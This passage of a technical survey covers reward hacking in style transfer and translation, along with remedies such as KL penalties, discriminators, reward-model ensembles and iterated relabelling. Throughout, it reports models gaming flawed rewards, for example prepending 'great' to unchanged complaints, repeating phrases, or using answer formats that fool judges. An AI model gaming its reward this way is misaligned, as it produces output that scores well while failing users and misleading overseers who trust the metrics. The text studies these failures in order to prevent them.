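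They didn't test reward training, but they expect interference to be weaker when a metric influences training than when it picks the outputs directly. When they used CometKiwi only to choose training data, BLEU rose from 21.7 to 26.2 and the neural metrics also improved. But training can also change a model's outputs much more than choosing among 20 ordinary translations can, as BLEURT's hotel review shows. Interference can also affect language-model judges. Selecting Chinese-to-English translations with Prometheus 2 raised its own average score from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

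### How well style-transfer metrics agree with people

For style transfer, how closely content scores match human ratings depends heavily on which outputs people rate. Pauli and colleagues compared the two on ordinary system outputs and on their test with planted errors. The table gives the correlations, with the average over five datasets in the first column.

| Content score | Ordinary outputs | Test with planted errors | Sentiment part of that test |
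|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU with the input | 0.57 | −0.17 | −0.82 |
| Sentence-embedding cosine | 0.62 | 0.01 | −0.50 |
| BERTScore with the input | 0.69 | 0.11 | −0.38 |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

On ordinary outputs, BERTScore looks slightly better than a language model with 70 billion parameters. Pauli and colleagues suggest this is because good outputs in those datasets happen to resemble their inputs. On the planted errors, BLEU scores the wrong rewrite higher, and the prompted model, whose prompt specifies the expected change of style, clearly does better. The sentiment part has only 50 rewrites, so the figure of −0.82 is rough, but the true value is almost certainly negative.

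Language models can judge style especially well. For English sentiment transfer, Mukherjee and colleagues found that GPT-4's style scores had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings, compared with 0.51 for a classifier's accuracy. For content, GPT-4's correlation was 0.42, below BERTScore's 0.50. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reached only 0.16 on style, so the result depends on which model is prompted.

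Some of the highest figures for agreement with human ratings come from comparing average scores. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 between a language-model judge's style ratings and human ones, based on mean scores for five models in four styles. Averaging cancels errors on single sentences, so this figure doesn't show how well the judge would work as a reward.

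Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, object to using correlation to compare metrics with human ratings, because it can shift from one dataset or language to another. They instead fit a regression that predicts human ratings from a metric, and compare its errors with those of always guessing the mean. Over 32 metrics and 10 languages, they found that simple string and embedding measures can match strong language-model judges after this calibration. This result is useful to anyone with a small budget and some human ratings. It probably doesn't extend to a model trained on the metric, because training changes the kind of text the model produces, which also changes the relation between score and rating that the regression was fitted to.

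### Designing the human evaluation

Human evaluation is common in this field but inconsistent. Of the 23 papers that Krishna and colleagues surveyed, 17 included a human evaluation. According to a survey of 97 studies cited in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), researchers did not fully specify their protocols and had no common standard.

The same rater should judge style, meaning and fluency for each output. Li and colleagues did this on scales from 1 to 5 and counted an output as successful only if it scored at least 4 on all three. On Yelp, a system that retrieved a real positive or negative sentence averaged 4.2 for sentiment, 2.7 for content and 4.2 for grammar. Their best system averaged 4.0, 3.7 and 3.3. The retrieval system had a higher overall mean (3.70 against 3.67) but succeeded on fewer sentences (25% against 29%).

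Human evaluation can miss a trivial edit if it leaves out a question. Krishna and colleagues asked raters only whether an output was grammatical and whether it was a paraphrase of the input. They left style to a classifier because untrained workers find styles such as Shakespeare's hard to judge. But an unchanged copy of a grammatical sentence gets full marks on both questions. When the style is sentiment, any reader can judge it, so there is no excuse for omitting the style question.

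Raters also need a way to reject both outputs, because otherwise the less bad of two failures would count as a win. In the evaluation for *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026), raters see a sample of the target author's writing and two rewrites, and choose A, B, "Tie" or "Neither". They then see the original and compare the same two rewrites for meaning.

Li and colleagues noticed that people judge a sentence largely relative to the others shown with it. Raters should therefore see all the systems' outputs for one input in the same batch, and ratings from different studies aren't comparable.

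**Agreement.** Raw agreement between raters can mislead. If two raters each mark 90% of outputs as fluent at random, they agree $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. The two random raters would have an alpha of about 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. Pauli and colleagues obtained 0.77 for content in their test with planted errors, where the mistakes are concrete. Thillainathan and colleagues report both alpha and raw agreement, and put two attention checks into each session of 20 items. More raters can average out carelessness, but they can't rescue a question without a clear answer.

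**Sample size.** Suppose raters accept a share $p_1$ of one system's outputs and $p_2$ of another's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

rated outputs. For 45% against 55%, this gives $7.84\times0.495/0.01\approx 388$, or about 400 per system. A difference of 5 points near 50% needs about 1,560. With 100 outputs per system, as in the ratings that Liu and colleagues collected, the smallest difference a pass rate could reliably show is about 20 points. With the 50 per system of Thillainathan and colleagues, it is 28. Li and colleagues, with 400 sentences per dataset, had enough to detect 10 points.

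The formula counts independent judgements, and three ratings of one output aren't independent. If ratings of the same output have a correlation of 0.5, 300 ratings of 100 outputs provide only as much information as $300/(1+2\times0.5)=150$ independent ratings. It is usually better to spend the money on rating more outputs than on rating each one several times. Giving every system the same inputs also helps. If two systems' verdicts differ on only 30% of the inputs, about 235 inputs are enough to detect a 10-point difference between the systems.

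### When the raters are wrong

If people can also be fooled, rater error might explain a gap between scores and ratings. Google's researchers observed that raters fluent in both languages didn't always understand a sentence well enough to rate its translation, and the researchers disagreed with some of the ratings. On Google's production data, human translations averaged between 4.6 and 5.5 out of 6. In the evaluation by Li and colleagues, only 75% of the human rewrites on Yelp and 44% on Amazon counted as successful. Some of those rewrites may have been poor, but a method that rejects more than half of the human work, as this one did on Amazon, is a crude measure of quality.

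Raters' systematic mistakes are a bigger problem than their random ones. Random mistakes make differences between systems harder to detect, but they don't favour any system, and a larger sample reduces their effect. Fluent text is the most likely cause of systematic mistakes. Readers easily marked down the broken summaries that ROUGE training produced, but they can't tell that a smooth sentence has dropped a warning or changed a date unless they compare it with the source.

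Raters should see the source and answer a concrete question, such as whether the customer is still complaining about anything. Including a few superficial edits, such as complaints with "great" added in front, will show whether raters catch the failure that the study is meant to measure. If they accept these edits, their approval of the trained model is weak evidence that its outputs are good.

Training on an automatic score also favours outputs that exploit the score's errors, a problem that human ratings usually avoid. They avoid it only if raters' judgements are not used during development. When a team chooses reward weights or checkpoints by reading outputs, it favours outputs whose flaws it misses, so the final ratings should come from people who were not involved in those choices.

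## Changing the reward or the training

After finding an exploit, a developer can limit how much training changes the model, add to the reward a score that the exploit lowers, fix the faulty scorer, or optimise less. These methods block different exploits, and none blocks them all.

### Keeping the model near its starting point

The most common repair is the KL penalty. In the form that Pang and colleagues use, training maximises

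$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\Big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before reward training and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over outputs, the logarithm is the KL divergence, measured in units called nats. It is a sum over words, so the model pays for words that it now writes more often than $\pi_0$ did.

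This measure depends on how probable each word is under the starting model, not on how the word changes the meaning, so a one-word insertion can add very little to it. Suppose the starting model opens 1% of its rewrites with "great" and then copies the complaint. For a trained model that always does so, the first word adds $\ln 100\approx4.6$ nats and the copied words add nothing. In the earlier frozen patty example, the product of the two scores was 0.10 for an unchanged complaint and 0.84 for the one-word edit. With $\beta=0.01$, the edit therefore gains 0.74 and incurs a penalty of 0.046. A thorough rewrite with six new words, each of which the starting model would have chosen 5% of the time, adds 18 nats.

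The best policy under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. For a cheap edit $c$ and a genuine edit $g$, this means

$$\frac{\pi^*(c)}{\pi^*(g)}=\frac{\pi_0(c)}{\pi_0(g)}\;e^{(R_c-R_g)/\beta}.$$

If the starting model produces the superficial edit more often than the genuine one, and the superficial edit also earns a higher reward, no value of $\beta$ makes the genuine edit more likely. If the starting model produces the genuine edit ten times as often, but the superficial edit earns 0.17 more reward, $\beta$ must exceed $0.17/\ln10\approx0.07$ for the genuine edit to remain more likely.

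The penalty is therefore good at blocking text that the starting model would almost never write, such as strings of nonsense words, but weak against faults that the starting model already has. In the BLEURT experiment of Pang and colleagues, translations of long sentences became repetitive even with a large $\beta$. Pang and colleagues note that ordinary training often already gives repetitive text a high probability. Choosing $\beta$ also requires some measure of quality other than the reward.

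### How true quality rises and then falls

Training that raises the reward usually improves the text at first. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when the improvement ends. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised answers against a small model while tracking the large model's score, which they treated as the true quality.

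They used both reinforcement learning (RL) and best-of-$n$ selection (keeping the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs). If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in true quality closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d=a/2b$ and the whole gain is gone at twice that $d$, or four times the KL divergence. For RL, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The small model's score continues to rise throughout.

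If the small model's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, true quality would rise more slowly than the reward but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike the small model's training data. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the fall. A KL penalty had a similar effect to stopping early, since it didn't improve the quality reached at a given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

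They also point out that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. Putting "great" in front of every complaint is such a change, so a low KL divergence doesn't show that a rewriting model is safe.

A 2026 update asks how far one can optimise with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified setting that the gain in true reward is at most

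$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ the number of labelled comparisons, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the true reward, and $p$ the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Even with $p=1$, raising $M$ from 600 to 300,000 lifts the data's limit on the gain by only 37%.

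In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, peak quality closely followed the square root of $\ln M$ across that range, though for the smallest reward model $\ln M$ fitted almost as well. They used labels from a 70-billion-parameter model and selected or reweighted existing answers. They have not yet tested the law with human labels or by training a policy.

### Adding a discriminator

The Yelp repair used a discriminator, which learns to tell the model's outputs from human text during training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train theirs to maximise

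$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{human}}[\log D(z)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{model}}[\log(1-D(z))],$$

where $D(z)$ is its estimate of the probability that $z$ is human. The best possible discriminator computes $D=\rho/(\rho+\pi)$, where $\rho$ and $\pi$ are the rates at which people and the model produce $z$. Suppose "great" followed by an ungrammatical complaint opens 50% of outputs but only 1% of human reviews. If the discriminator reads only that opening, $D$ is about 0.02, so the exploit loses nearly all of its reward from this term. If the model reduces the opening to 1% of outputs, $D$ returns to 0.5. The discriminator therefore penalises overuse of any pattern, and no one has to identify the pattern first.

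Human-like text can still be the wrong answer. A discriminator given only the output, like the Yelp one, can't detect that a fluent sentence has lost half of the input. Damani and colleagues also give their discriminator the prompt, and they count its score toward the reward only when the output passes a correctness check. On a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed check, this raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, while training on the check alone led the model to exploit the flaw. On a separate bug-fixing task, training on the discriminator alone produced small, human-looking edits but didn't improve accuracy.

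*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) explains two reasons why discriminators are hard to train. First, the reward changes whenever the discriminator does, so the model is training toward a goal that keeps changing. Second, a discriminator that learns too quickly gives every output a score near zero, which leaves the model with little information about which outputs are better. GRPO may make this second problem worse by magnifying tiny differences between near-zero scores.

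Wu and colleagues' system accompanies a melody with chords. With a reward for harmony alone, it had learned to repeat a few safe chords, and a KL penalty didn't prevent this. To stabilise the discriminator, they first update it once for every five updates of the music model. After 200 steps, they update it only when the average reward it has recently given, $-\log(1-D)$, exceeds 1, which corresponds to a $D$ of about 0.63. This gives the music model time to catch up. The accompaniment became more varied and more harmonious as a result.

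*Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports stable training when a text generator and a discriminator take turns over several stages. But a stable discriminator can still make mistakes. In *Limitation Learning* (2025), which trained a dialogue model this way, the replies with the highest reward consisted of one word and a question mark, and a few random strings of tokens also scored highly.

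A recent alternative uses a strong language model as a fixed discriminator. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters writes an answer, and DeepSeek V4 Flash estimates the probability that DeepSeek wrote it. The Qwen model's reward is the logarithm of that probability. DeepSeek is not given the correct answers, yet the Qwen model's accuracy rose by 5.4 to 13.0 percentage points on four tasks: commonsense questions, mathematics, programming and database queries.

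This could have happened only if answers that sounded like the stronger model also tended to be correct. To test this, the researchers took 100 correct answers per task and either made each one wrong with a minimal edit or added a harmless line at the start. On every task, the error changed the reward more than the harmless line did. For commonsense and mathematics, however, the edit changed only the final answer, so the judge's reward may have changed because the new answer contradicted the reasoning above it.

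A fixed judge gives the model a stable target, but it can't adapt to an exploit. When GPT-5 Mini was the judge, accuracy in mathematics fell by 22.7 points because the model began to write its final answers in a format that the test program rejected. Nothing led the judge to penalize the format, and the rate at which it claimed the answers rose from 85% to 88%. The researchers suggest adding a simple format check. None of these experiments involved rewriting.

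### Repairing the scorer

If the scorer misrates a particular kind of text, developers can add examples of that text to its training data. For a sentiment classifier, a program can put words of praise in front of thousands of real complaints and label the results as complaints. Labeling takes almost no work because the edit leaves the meaning unchanged. Retraining a language-model judge on near-empty answers was the same kind of fix. Such fixes work against the pattern developers planned for and close variants, but a different word in a different place may still produce a wrong score.

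Adversarial training automatically searches for new failures and adds them to the training data. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) treats this as a game between a generator and a reward model that grades reasoning steps. It shows that the game converges under certain conditions, but leaves open whether large-scale training is stable.

The model's own outputs are another source of examples. The Amazon repair labelled all of them as failures, which needs no annotators but gives good rewrites the same label as bad ones. The classifier therefore partly learns to recognise the generator instead of the sentiment. Human labels avoid this, but they cost money and go out of date as training changes the outputs.

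**Fresh labels in rounds.** Developers can repeatedly collect labels on the current model's outputs, retrain the reward model and train the generator again. Gao and colleagues used their RL curve to predict that relabelling adds $b\,d\ln k$ to true quality if $k$ rounds cover a total distance $d$ in equal steps. Under this formula, the second round adds $0.69\,bd$, the third $0.41\,bd$ and the fourth $0.29\,bd$.

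Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models, again using a large reward model in place of people. After one round, heavy optimisation pushed true quality below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, quality stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, which fits the shrinking gains Gao and colleagues predicted. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round.

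The two most important choices were to train the reward model on labels from all rounds, not just the latest, and to restart the generator from its original state each round instead of continuing from the previous one. Restarting was safer because a generator that had already over-optimised often failed to recover. This finding by Wolf and colleagues is a reason to discard a model that has learned to insert "great", instead of just retraining it with a better reward.

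Relabelling can remove any exploit, but only if annotators recognise it. Pang and colleagues warn that translation would need bilingual annotators in every round.

**Ensembles.** An ensemble combines several reward models, usually copies trained with different random seeds. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the plain average with two more cautious rules:

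$$R_{\min}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=\bar R-\lambda\cdot\tfrac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i-\bar R)^2,$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of the $k$ models' rewards. Both rules lower the reward when the models disagree.

With five reward models, the cautious rules eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-$n$ selection for $n$ up to 12,500, even after the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels. In RL, the rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no visible loss of quality. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

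In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found more persistent failures with real human preference data. Their ensembles also beat single reward models. When an ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds selected the best of 64 summaries, an evaluator preferred its selection to the starting model's summary 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% for a single reward model.

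But all the reward models in an ensemble shared some errors. After RL with an ensemble reward for helpfulness, about 50% of answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries from models trained for general quality doubled in length, while those from models trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on text far from their training data.

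In sentiment transfer, using the lowest score from an ensemble of classifiers as the reward blocks exploits that rely on one network's quirks, but not those that rely on a spurious feature all the networks learned from the same reviews. Suppose five classifiers give a nonsense trigger probabilities of 0.90, 0.15, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15 for "positive". The minimum is 0.10, so the exploit fails. If they give a complaint with "great" added in front 0.95, 0.93, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.94, the minimum is 0.92, so the exploit works.

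Ensembles also multiply the computation needed for scoring. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys ways to reduce it, such as giving one network several output layers or averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. None of these methods adds the missing information about which correlations are spurious.

### Optimising less

Developers can avoid much of the problem by training a small model to imitate pairs written by a strong language model, instead of training it to maximise a score. Training then doesn't favour edits that raise the score without improving the text, unless the strong model made such edits.

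*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* compares imitation with the indistinguishability reward, though not on rewriting. Fine-tuning the small model on 1,000 DeepSeek answers per task gave accuracies within 3 points of those from the reward. Imitation's results also varied less between runs, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points against 1.6 to 4.0. However, imitation limits the student to roughly what its teacher can do, and the student copies the teacher's mistakes. Filtering the pairs with a style classifier also brings back some selection for that classifier's errors.

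Best-of-$n$ selection with a small $n$ is another option, because it can raise an output's probability at most $n$-fold. Suppose a share $q$ of the starting model's rewrites are cheap edits, and the reward always scores them highest. Selection then returns a cheap edit with probability $1-(1-q)^n$:

| Cheap edits at the start | $n=4$ | $n=16$ | $n=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 20% | 59% | 97% | almost 100% |

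Training on the same reward could push both rows towards 100%. Selection is therefore much safer than training when the starting model rarely makes the edit, but it helps little if that model already tends to copy. It also multiplies the compute needed for every rewrite by $n$, because the model never improves.

Training directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality rises and then falls as the model moves away from its starting point, following the same kind of curve that Gao and colleagues found for RL. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

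### Does each patch open a new loophole?

One view is that patching a reward never ends. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all possible policies, an imperfect reward is almost always hackable, so a finite list of penalties can't make it safe. Some practical evidence supports this view. In Pang and colleagues' translation runs, the overused expression differed from run to run, and they expect that suppressing one would lead the model to others that are harder to spot. WALAR's language check led to mixed-language sentences, which needed another fix.

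A reward only has to rank correctly the outputs that a given model can reach with a given amount of training, not every possible text. Skalse and colleagues' theorem allows imperfect rewards to be safe when the set of policies is finite. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exploits that the generator almost never sampled didn't become common, even when the judge would have accepted them. WALAR's repairs did come to an end, and native speakers preferred the resulting model's translations.

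The disagreement is largely about whether the set of outputs a generator can reach stays small. Gao and colleagues found that a generator with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, though they compared only two sizes. Pang and colleagues cite experiments in games and simulated control tasks where more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more. Longer training also lets a model of any size reach more outputs.

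The case for fixed penalties seems stronger when a rewriting model trains briefly from a good starting point, because its outputs are short and a few checks can cover the edits it is likely to sample. The case is weaker for long training runs and open-ended text, where repairs that adapt, such as a discriminator or fresh labels, have an advantage. After any repair, a model can pass the old tests and still have found new exploits, so someone has to read the highest-scoring outputs again.

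### Symptoms and first repairs

The repairs below are starting points, because one symptom can have several causes.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First repair |
|---|---|---|
| A strong style word added to an almost unchanged input | The classifier reacts to single words, and the content score favours small edits | Retrain the classifier on such edits with their correct labels, then add a discriminator |
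| Unrelated topic words, such as "game" | A spurious feature in the labelled data | Balance the topics across labels and add labelled outputs to the classifier's data |
| Copied input or the wrong language | No score penalises copying | Give the minimum reward to outputs that fail a copy or language check |
| Very short or empty outputs | The reward measures accuracy but not coverage | Add a score for how much of the source the output covers |
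| Padding, repetition or invented additions | Extra text costs nothing or raises the score | Penalise excess length and text that the source doesn't support |
| The same sentence for many inputs | The scorer overrates that sentence | Restart from an earlier model and add a different kind of metric |
| Nonsense that one scorer accepts and others reject | A quirk of one network | Use the lowest score from an ensemble |
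| A secondary score rises while the main one falls | The secondary score is easier to earn | Pay the secondary score only when the main one passes |
| The reward rises while human ratings fall | Over-optimisation | Return to the checkpoint that people rated highest and label new outputs |
| The discriminator scores every output near zero | The discriminator is learning too quickly | Update it less often |
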